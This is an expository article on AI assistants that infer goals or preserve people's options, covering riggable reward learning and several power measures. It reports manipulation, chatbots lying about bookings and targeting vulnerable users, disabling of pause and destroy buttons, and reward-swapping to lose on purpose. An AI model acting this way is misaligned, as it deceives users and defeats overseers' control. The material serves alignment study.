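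If the robot asked, the undecided cook could say that they haven't decided. Ghose and colleagues argue against relying on questions because repeated questions are a burden, some people can't easily speak, and a person who asks for oatmeal may still leave the toppings unclear. They suggest combining language with steering in future, so that the robot narrows down the goals from what people say and works out the details from what they do. Without a conversation, the robot may fetch a parfait glass when it sees the undecided cook reach for the sugar. If the cook then makes a parfait because the glass is already out, the robot has influenced the goal it was trying to learn.

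## When the assistant can change what it learns

The case of the undecided cook suggests that an assistant may be able to manipulate the person's goal as well as the mixing weight. If it scores itself by whatever goal the person ends up with, it can do well either by finding out what they want or by getting them to want something easy to provide.

### Cheaper to persuade than to ask

Suppose that in the four-room hall the posterior gives the kitchen 0.4 and each other room 0.2. The weight follows confidence in the inferred goal, as Brown suggested, so the assistant scores each plan by

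c × value for the inferred goal + (1 − c) × share of the options kept

where c is the highest probability in the posterior. Keeping all four doors usable is worth 0.6 and keeps every option, so it scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84.

The assistant also has two plans that raise c to 1. It can ask the person which room they want, with a penalty of 0.05, and then clear the path to that room. Or it can talk up the kitchen until they want to go there, with a penalty of 0.02, and clear that path. The last column of the table gives each plan's average worth, judged by the goal the person held at the start.

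| Plan | c when the assistant clears or keeps doors | Score | Worth by the earlier goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the way to the kitchen now | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Keep four doors usable | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then clear the right path | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Persuade, then clear the way to the kitchen | 1 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The assistant chooses persuasion, which by the person's earlier goal is the worst of the four plans.

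Fixing the weight c solves only part of the problem, because the assistant can no longer change the weight but can still change the goal. With c fixed at 0.4, the assistant gains nothing by persuading, but it also won't clear the path for someone who has named their room, because clearing scores 0.55 and keeping the doors usable scores 0.84. With c fixed at 0.7, it will clear the path for that person. But persuading then scores highest again, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for asking and 0.72 for keeping the doors usable.

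The moving weight introduces a new fault because it can reward the assistant for staying ignorant. Keeping the doors usable scores 1 − 0.4c. Before the person has moved, c is 0.25 and the score is 0.90. One step towards the kitchen at β = 1 raises c to 0.48 and lowers the score to 0.81. The score keeps falling until c reaches about 0.79, where clearing the path becomes the better plan. An assistant that expects only a little evidence would therefore score higher by not observing the person.

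### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it has a reason to interfere with the learning. They define a learning process as any rule that takes the full history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function.

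A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen. Asking the person in the hall doesn't change this average. There is a 40% chance that they will say "the kitchen", so the average probability of the kitchen after the answer is still 0.4. Persuading them to choose the kitchen raises it to 1, so a process that accepts the persuaded goal is riggable.

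A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter. The agent then learns by working out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because both would give the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can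 still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

Armstrong and colleagues built this as a small gridworld, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent that asks nobody treats both careers as equally likely to be right. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother *would* say, whether or not it asked her.

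| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
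| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because banking becomes the official goal only once it hears her answer. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor.

The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent throw away reward with certainty. The policy the agent rates best then does worse than some other policy according to *every* reward function it might learn. For example, if asking the mother reduces the reward by an extra 1 whichever career is right, the child who knows both answers still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. The persuasive assistant also throws away reward, because whichever room the person wanted,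 persuading them and then clearing the way to the kitchen is worth 0.02 less than clearing it without persuading them.

An unriggable process never leads to this loss, but it isn't always safe. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because it is easier to lose on purpose than to win.

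By a second theorem, any unriggable process has the same average result as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes then lead to the same best behaviour. The two properties are therefore mathematically close, but the equivalent process may have goals that nobody would choose. In the coin-toss version of the career example, when both parents say "banker", it gives the child 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

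### Putting the goal out of reach

The incentive to manipulate disappears if the agent's actions can't affect which goal counts. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. The incentive disappears again if the instruction refers to what someone *would have* written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

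This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever the process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. In the hall, the default could be to stand still, so the assistant would serve the goal the person would have had if the assistant had said nothing. Persuasion then has an expected value of 0.38, which is the 0.4 chance that the person wanted the kitchen anyway minus a penalty of 0.02. This is lower than the value of asking, so asking is now the best plan.

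The assistant no longer gains by changing the person's mind, but it may still be wrong about what they would have wanted, since nobody can observe a conversation that didn't happen.

However, this repair moves the designer towards the other half of Brown's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that an uninfluenceable one requires the designer to define many things rigorously in advance. For example, if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". The paper leaves open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

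### Whose goals count

Judging persuasion by the person's earlier goal gives a sensible answer in the hall, but people also change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In another version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

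"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" models an assistant's influence on what it learns by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the assistant does. The person's earlier and later selves can then score the same event differently, so a designer has to decide whose scores count. The paper compares eight ways to decide.

| Answer | Goals that judge the assistant | Main drawback |
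|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person held at the start | Holds people to them |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held at each moment without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
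| Constrained real-time | Current goals, with a ban on altering how goals develop | May leave little except inaction |
| Myopic | Current goals, looking one step ahead | Limits what the assistant can do, and doesn't rule out all influence |
| Privileged | One set of goals chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every set of goals the person could come to hold | May leave only inaction |

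In the paper, the last answer is called ParetoUD. It requires that each of the person's possible selves find a policy at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. It also requires that no other policy meeting that condition be better for one self without being worse for another.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. Under the real-time answer, the assistant scores higher by converting Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead. Under the final answer, it scores higher by converting him even if it plans only one step ahead, because only the converted Bob's preferences count.

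The initial answer protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the assistant learns his goals, the assistant's best policy is to keep him a believer, and to convert him back if he ever becomes a sceptic. Retraining the assistant on his current goals doesn't necessarily help, because if it has kept him a believer, he will ask it to continue. This is the value lock-in that Brown was trying to avoid.

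Judging by initial goals doesn't remove all influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, which is scored at −10 for every further step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it.

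Shortening the assistant's planning horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and gives others less time to produce reward. It can also leave later harms out of the assistant's planning. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes a reader's trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

The unanimous answer brings back the hovering copilot, even though it sounds safest. Suppose that doing nothing leaves all four doors usable, and that the assistant could talk the person into wanting any of the rooms. The person might then come to hold any of the four goals. If they ask for the kitchen, clearing the way there is worth 0 to the possible future self who wants the study, while doing nothing is worth 0.6 to that self. The rule therefore forbids clearing the way, because the assistant could persuade the person to want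 the study, even though that will never happen.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight answers either risk bad influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no neat solution. They also show that the mathematics can't settle the matter, because a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence look welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose goals count.

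### Options that exist only in the mind

An assistant can also manipulate a measure of options, even though choice maximisation doesn't rely on what the person wants. Brown imagined a person in a room with a lever and a closed door. If empowerment depends on what the person believes they can do, telling them that the lever opens the door raises their empowerment from 0 bits to 1 bit, even if the lever isn't connected to anything. Before, they thought that nothing they did would get them out, and now they see two possible outcomes.

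A measure that ignores beliefs has the opposite fault, because it counts a working lever as an option even for someone who doesn't know what the lever does. A designer might count only outcomes that the person can bring about *and* believes they can. A true tip about the lever would then add 1 bit, and a false tip would add nothing. But the assistant could still choose which real options to mention.

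Brown's own reply was that lying erodes trust. Over many meetings, an assistant that people have stopped believing can no longer empower them by telling them things, so the best long-run policy may have to rely on statements they can check. Suppose a lie adds 1 bit today but, if discovered, stops the assistant from adding half a bit honestly at each of ten later meetings. The lie gives an expected net gain only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. With two later meetings, it gives one unless discovery is certain. Trust therefore protects people who deal with the same assistant for a long time and can test what it tells them, but it does little for someone who never pulls the lever to check.

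Measures based on behaviour, such as effective empowerment, have a similar weakness. Someone who always walks to the kitchen scores 0 bits, because their choice is completely predictable. If the assistant unsettles them so much that they wander into one of the four rooms at random, their score rises to 2 bits. An assistant might also gain by influencing which goals the designer counts when measuring a person's power.

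### Language models trained on users' approval

The clearest experimental evidence of this kind of manipulation concerns chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These ratings reflected the user's reaction to the conversation, so a model could raise them by helping the user or by influencing the reaction in other ways.

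They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

- People with a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, talked to a therapy chatbot and gave good ratings if it encouraged them.
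- People asked the model to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool failed, but they couldn't see that.
- People asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation highly.
- People asked political questions that revealed their own views.

All four assistants began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of the trip. The advice chatbot left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The political chatbot agreed with extreme opinions. The same problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

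Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

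This matters for any weight that responds to average results. With a target of 5%, Overman and Bayati's rule would loosen its controls on an assistant that harmed 2% of people, even if all of them reported it. The vulnerable users here gave the harmful answers a thumbs-up. The problem also didn't show up in standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model's scores were no different after training with 2% vulnerable users.

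Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

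The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In it, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This may be evidence of intent, though the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues say that the setting in which harmful choices always turn out to be enjoyable is unrealistic. They argue this matters less than it seems because a model can seek out even a small minority who give such ratings. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that training on their feedback can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues used small models and conversations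 of one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm, so the experiments don't show what a model that plans a long campaign of persuasion would do.

### Can anyone define manipulation?

To forbid manipulation, a designer must first define it. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that either manipulation or empowerment has a useful definition. He argues that people ordinarily understand both through an intuition about free will. We feel empowered when we bring about what we want through our own will, and manipulated when our actions trace back to someone else's. This intuition treats a person's will as uncaused, but every desire has causes, which can include other people's words. The better an AI can predict how a remark will change someone's wishes, the less sense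 it makes to ask whether the resulting choice was really theirs.

Byrnes goes through the alternatives he knows of. One, which Max Harms offered as a stopgap, penalises any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that true information changes what people want too. Harms replied that he meant only people's ultimate values, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed.

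This reply depends on how the designer describes the person's goal. Suppose the person in the hall is heading for the kitchen to get scissors, but the assistant knows that the scissors are in the study. Telling the person and clearing the way to the study is worth 0 if the designer described their earlier goal as reaching the kitchen, and 1 if the designer described it as getting the scissors. Judging by earlier goals can therefore allow good advice, but someone first has to decide which of the person's wishes are ultimate and which are only means.

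A more promising idea is an AI that provides information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks it has a lot of merit, but he rejects it because explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that works hard to change a person's beliefs will also change their desires. This objection is strongest for the AI he has in mind, a future system with brain-like motivations that explains new discoveries to people. It is weaker for a robot that moves boxes, which could do its job without being able to argue for putting them in the kitchen.

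Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. John Wentworth argued that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and that the processes working on those parts must avoid overwriting each other's goals. He took this as a sign that a natural form of non-manipulation exists, although he admitted that the argument doesn't show what it is. Byrnes answered that human minds keep the larger goal in view while working on a part of it, so they don't depend on separate processes leaving each other's goals alone.

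Another reader pointed out that deception, at least, can be defined without a theory of free will. One party says something false or incomplete, and the other predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first. This definition covers the false claim about the lever and the lie about the booking, but not an assistant that makes someone want the kitchen by praising it truthfully.

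In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell concedes that an AI working to empower people might do so best by manipulating them. He considers this a trade-off for any approach to alignment and compares it to the one parents face with their children.

The most practical suggestion was for the person to tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that they could decide. Another reader pointed out that an AI that also has other goals will look for ways of influencing people that they don't recognise as manipulation. So the suggestion works only if the AI gives more weight to following the instruction than to anything it could gain by getting round it.

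One commenter described a proposal from ARC Theory, an alignment research group, that avoids relying on any single self. The AI considers the future self that each possible action would produce, and takes an action only if those selves broadly approve of it. In the hall, suppose the assistant could talk the person into any of the four rooms or say nothing, which gives five possible selves. The self steered to the kitchen would approve of that steering, and perhaps the self left alone would too, but the other three wouldn't, so the assistant doesn't do it. The result depends on how much each self's opinion counts, though. If the assistant had ten ways to praise the kitchen and one for each other room, and every self had an equal vote, most of the selves would approve of steering the person to the kitchen.

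## Measuring power over many possible goals instead of inferring one

An assistant gains by changing what a person wants only if its score depends on what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) remove that dependence in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their assistant estimates each person's chances of attaining each of many goals they might have, and tries to keep those chances high, without forming beliefs about anyone's actual goal. Unlike empowerment, this score counts only influence that helps a person attain one of these goals.

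### Scoring every goal at once

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's capability for a goal is

- 1 if the goal already holds
- 0 if the episode has ended without it
- γ × the average capability at the next step in every other case

The discount factor γ is below 1. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced for each step it takes. To calculate it, the assistant needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, including their mistakes, but it doesn't need to know which goal they have. It then combines the capabilities into the person's individual power, in bits:

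individual power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of capability^ζ

Someone who can attain any of four goals immediately and for certain has 2 bits of power. Each capability is raised to the exponent ζ (zeta), which sets how much reliability matters. If ζ is 2 and each of the four capabilities falls to 0.5, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

Suppose that in the four-room hall, the capability for each room with a usable door is 0.6 when the assistant keeps four doors usable, 0.8 when it keeps two, and 1 when it clears the way to one. The table gives the person's power in bits.

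| Plan | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 | ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep four doors usable | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| Keep two doors usable | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.29 |
| Clear the way to one room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant keeps four doors usable at ζ = 2, two at ζ = 3 and one at ζ = 4. (Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover every state, so staying in the hall would also be a goal. That adds 1 to each sum and doesn't change the order.)

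Capabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so they have a fixed scale, which inferred rewards lack. But as with rescaled rewards, the fire exit gets no more weight than the screwdriver.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. Relabelling the goals, or adding one the person can't attain, must not change the result. These conditions, together with one that lets the assistant compare goals independently, imply that the measure depends on a sum with one term per goal.

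Another axiom requires a person's power to rise when some capability moves from a goal they are less likely to attain to one they are more likely to attain, so the measure favors reliability. A further axiom requires that reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher. Together, these two axioms require each term to be the capability raised to an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across independent parts of a person's life.

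The axioms don't determine ζ. Heitzig and Potham argue for setting it to 2 by comparing two extremes. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks the outcome instead, with equal probability whatever the person does, they have (1 − ζ) × log₂ k bits. With ζ at 2, these values are equally far from zero. This symmetry doesn't show how people would trade a wide choice against a reliable one, which is the trade-off the assistant makes in the hall.

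They also chose ordinary discounting because it was the simplest form their axioms allowed, and they call that choice pragmatic.

### Taking orders without inferring goals

Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant that ignores what people want can still help someone who asks for the kitchen, because a promise to follow instructions raises a person's capability to achieve every goal. They describe an assistant with several buttons that labels each one with a plan it will carry out if the person presses it. It picks plans that together cover the possible goals as well as they can.

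Suppose the assistant in the hall promises to clear the way to whichever room the person names, and that having to ask reduces each capability from 1 to 0.95. The person then has log₂(4 × 0.95²) = 1.85 bits, compared with 0.53 if the assistant just keeps the doors usable. If the person is only pacing and never asks, all four doors stay usable.

The assistant's promise has to be binding. Once the person has asked for the kitchen, clearing the path leaves them 0 bits, while keeping the doors usable leaves them 0.53 bits, so an assistant that could reconsider would break the promise.

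The assistant also has to discount the future heavily enough to make the promise. If it can't move the boxes again and the person asks at the next step, they have 1.85 bits for one step and 0 after that. With the parameters for fairness over time and for uncertainty set to 1, the assistant makes the promise only if its discount factor is below about 0.58. On the day with fewer boxes, when keeping the doors usable gives a capability of 0.9, its discount factor has to be below about 0.04. A patient assistant would refuse to promise anything that permanently closes doors, much as the lander copilot refused to land.

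Modelling people's mistakes also affects how many options the assistant offers and whether it confirms a command. An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people choose badly from long menus, so Heitzig and Potham's assistant limits the number. If the person is noisily rational and ζ is 2, it offers about e^β − 1 options, which is 6 at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, it asks for confirmation once before acting.

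Its treatment of off switches is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or values its own help too highly. In their example, where the assistant's help adds 10 bits to a person's baseline of 90, it disables the pause button if it expects people to press it on more than about 9% of steps. An assistant that overestimates its usefulness would therefore be harder to stop.

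The only experiment is in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the proposal. A locked door in a small grid stood between a simulated person and their goal, and the assistant treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the method can work, but opening the door also increases the number of cells the person can reach, so an assistant that simply maximized the number of reachable states might have behaved the same way. The experiment didn't include such an assistant for comparison.

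### Power for several people

Helping one person can reduce another's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measured how often this happens in 400 generated layouts of a five-by-five grid, each containing a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained assistants to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant.

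| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowering the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts. The paper's definition counts any decrease, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how large the losses were.

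The 96% figure is much clearer. The assistant trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user, perhaps because those movements interfered with serving that goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moves at random. In another layout, a bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it did nothing for the user.

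The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighted both people equally, and the researchers say there is no obvious right answer about whom to prioritise.

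Heitzig and Potham's assistant combines people's power in a way that favours whoever has least:

present power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. With ξ (xi) at 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the assistant takes away the bystander's bit, the bystander's term rises to 1 and the sum exceeds 1 however much the user gains, so present power falls. With ξ at 0.5, the assistant will take the bit if doing so leaves the user with more than about 2.5 bits, roughly the power to choose among six outcomes with certainty. ξ therefore sets how one person's power is weighed against another's. It protects only the people the assistant includes in the sum, and Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who that should be.

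### Where the mixing weight went

To get long-term power, the assistant adds up a penalty for low present power at each future step, discounts later steps, and averages over what might happen:

long-term power = −log₂ of the average of (the sum, over future steps t, of γ_r^t × 2^(−η × present power))^ρ

It then picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × the long-term power that action would lead to). This leaves the designer seven parameters to set. The last column gives their values in the 2025 experiment.

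| Parameter | Effect of a higher value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | Favours goals the person can attain reliably | 2 |
| γ_h, the person's discount factor | Counts slow goals for more | 0.99 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful people more | 1 |
| η | Spreads power more evenly over time | 1.1 |
| γ_r, the assistant's discount factor | Counts future power for more | 0.99 |
| ρ | Makes the assistant avoid uncertainty more | 1, implicitly |
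| β_r | Makes the assistant pick the best-scoring action more often | 5 |

Heitzig and Potham's method infers no goal, so it has no coefficient for weighing one against the person's options. The designer still has to decide how readily the assistant will remove options, but several parameters now control this instead of a single mixing weight, and all of them are fixed in advance. In the hall example, ζ sets how many doors stay usable, and γ_r sets whether the assistant will promise to clear a path. Using separate parameters has some benefits, since each has its own meaning that people can discuss, and the assistant can't improve its score by changing any of them.

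The list of possible goals also helps determine the weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that individual power can be read as a measure of how likely the person is to succeed if every goal on the list is equally probable. By choosing the list, the designer therefore chooses a prior, which the assistant never updates.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that in a later version, the assistant could replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely each goal seems. Adjusting how fast the assistant learns would then move it between pure empowerment and pure assistance.

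In the hall, p is the probability that the person's goal is the kitchen. Clearing the way there scores p × 1^ζ = p, and keeping four doors usable scores 0.6^ζ. With ζ at 2, the assistant clears the path when p is above 0.36, but maximising the person's expected reward would require p above 0.6. After one step towards the kitchen at β = 1, p is 0.48, so the assistant clears the path and the person gets 0.48 on average instead of 0.6. The exponent is meant to favour reliable outcomes, but here it makes the assistant gamble on which goal the person has.

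The learning rate also becomes a mixing weight. If the assistant counts each step as full evidence, it clears the path after one step. It needs two steps if it counts each as half as much evidence, and six if it counts each as a tenth as much. The assistant also has a reason to persuade again, because talking the person into wanting the kitchen raises p.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using power as a limit. The assistant would infer and serve its user's goal, as in an assistance game, but couldn't take any action expected to leave people with less long-term power than they have now. This avoids a new coefficient. But in the hall, the assistant couldn't permanently block three doors even for someone who had asked for the kitchen.

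### How options and evidence are linked

Goal inference and choice maximisation have so far looked like competing aims. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a quantity called goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

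The floor comes from a simple way of guessing. An observer waits to see which goal comes about and guesses that the person wanted it. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into a minimum amount of information. With N equally likely goals and a guess that is right with probability at least c,

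floor = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) × log₂(N − 1)

where H(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. The formula applies when c is at least 1/N, and below that the floor is 0. If the person in the hall attains their goal 60% of the time, whichever room it is, watching them reveals at least 0.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify the room. If they always succeed, it reveals all 2.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the floor from individual power by replacing c with 2^(individual power) ÷ N. At ζ = 2, the same 60% success rate gives a c of 0.36 and a floor of 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is much weaker. The argument also assumes that no sequence of states satisfies two goals.

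Realised influence is the information that flows from the person's actions to later states as they pursue their goals. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. People also react to what they see, so the proof counts only the information flowing from actions to states. If the person's goal fully determines how they act in each situation, the two quantities are equal.

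Realised influence can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual one.

An assistant that removes a person's options therefore also removes its evidence of what they want. If the boxes block every door but the kitchen's, the person can only end up in the kitchen, and the assistant can't tell from that whether they wanted another room. If the assistant instead lets people attain whatever they want, it is sure to see evidence of what that is. Preserving the right options helps goal inference, at least while the assistant still has something to learn.

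According to the paper, Anthropic's Claude carried out the derivations, and other instances of Claude and Google's Gemini checked them. The argument for each step is short and relies on well-known results.

### Influence without goals, and evidence without success

The inequalities hold in only one direction, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person's behaviour reveals anything, and behaviour that does reveal something doesn't guarantee that the person gets what they want.

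Empowerment is a misleading measure in the earlier case of the two interfaces, where it is higher for seven irrelevant switches than for access to four rooms. The switches give 9 bits because at each of three steps the person can flip any one of them or wait, which makes eight possibilities and 3 bits per step. The useful interface gives about 3.70 bits because the person can only enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or not at all, which makes 13 possible sequences. With the switches, someone trying to reach a room keeps giving commands that do nothing, so goal revelation is 0 bits, compared with 2 bits on the useful interface.

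Goal revelation can also mislead, because it can stay high even when a person never gets what they want. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the interface delivers what they ask for 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. Watching the result reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that asking for either outcome produces the other. The result still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what the person wanted. But the person never gets it, and the floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0. An assistant that steers people only to learn their goals would have no reason to fix the wiring.

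Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

Goal revelation agreed with empowerment on the best of the 50 states in 57.8% of environments, and with the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related, although the paper compares the 41.8% figure to a coin flip. Even when the measures disagreed, their choices were often close. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

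These environments favour agreement because they contain no irrelevant switches or swapped wires. Agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, which suggests it would be lower in more realistic settings.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures would be a safe objective for an assistant by itself, but they suggest that designers could calculate a related lower bound from records of a system in use. Designers would need only a record of what each person was trying to do, how often people succeeded, and how many goals a typical episode satisfied, intended or not. With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of 1.2 goals satisfied per episode, people's behaviour must reveal at least 1.15 bits about which goal they are pursuing. A system that reliably thwarted people would also score above zero, so designers would have to check that the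 success rate is better than chance. The paper recommends the bound for monitoring only, because rewarding a system for its own measurements would corrupt them.

### Choosing the list of goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't count irrelevant switches because they aren't on its list of goals. The measure therefore depends heavily on that list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result.

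In the hall, a small distortion of the goal set is enough to change the assistant's choice. Suppose the designer replaces "reach the kitchen" with two goals, making tea and fetching scissors, both of which the person can attain once they can get to the kitchen. With ζ at 2, clearing the way to the kitchen now gives 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit, while keeping all four doors usable gives 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The assistant therefore blocks the other three doors, although nothing about the person or the building has changed.

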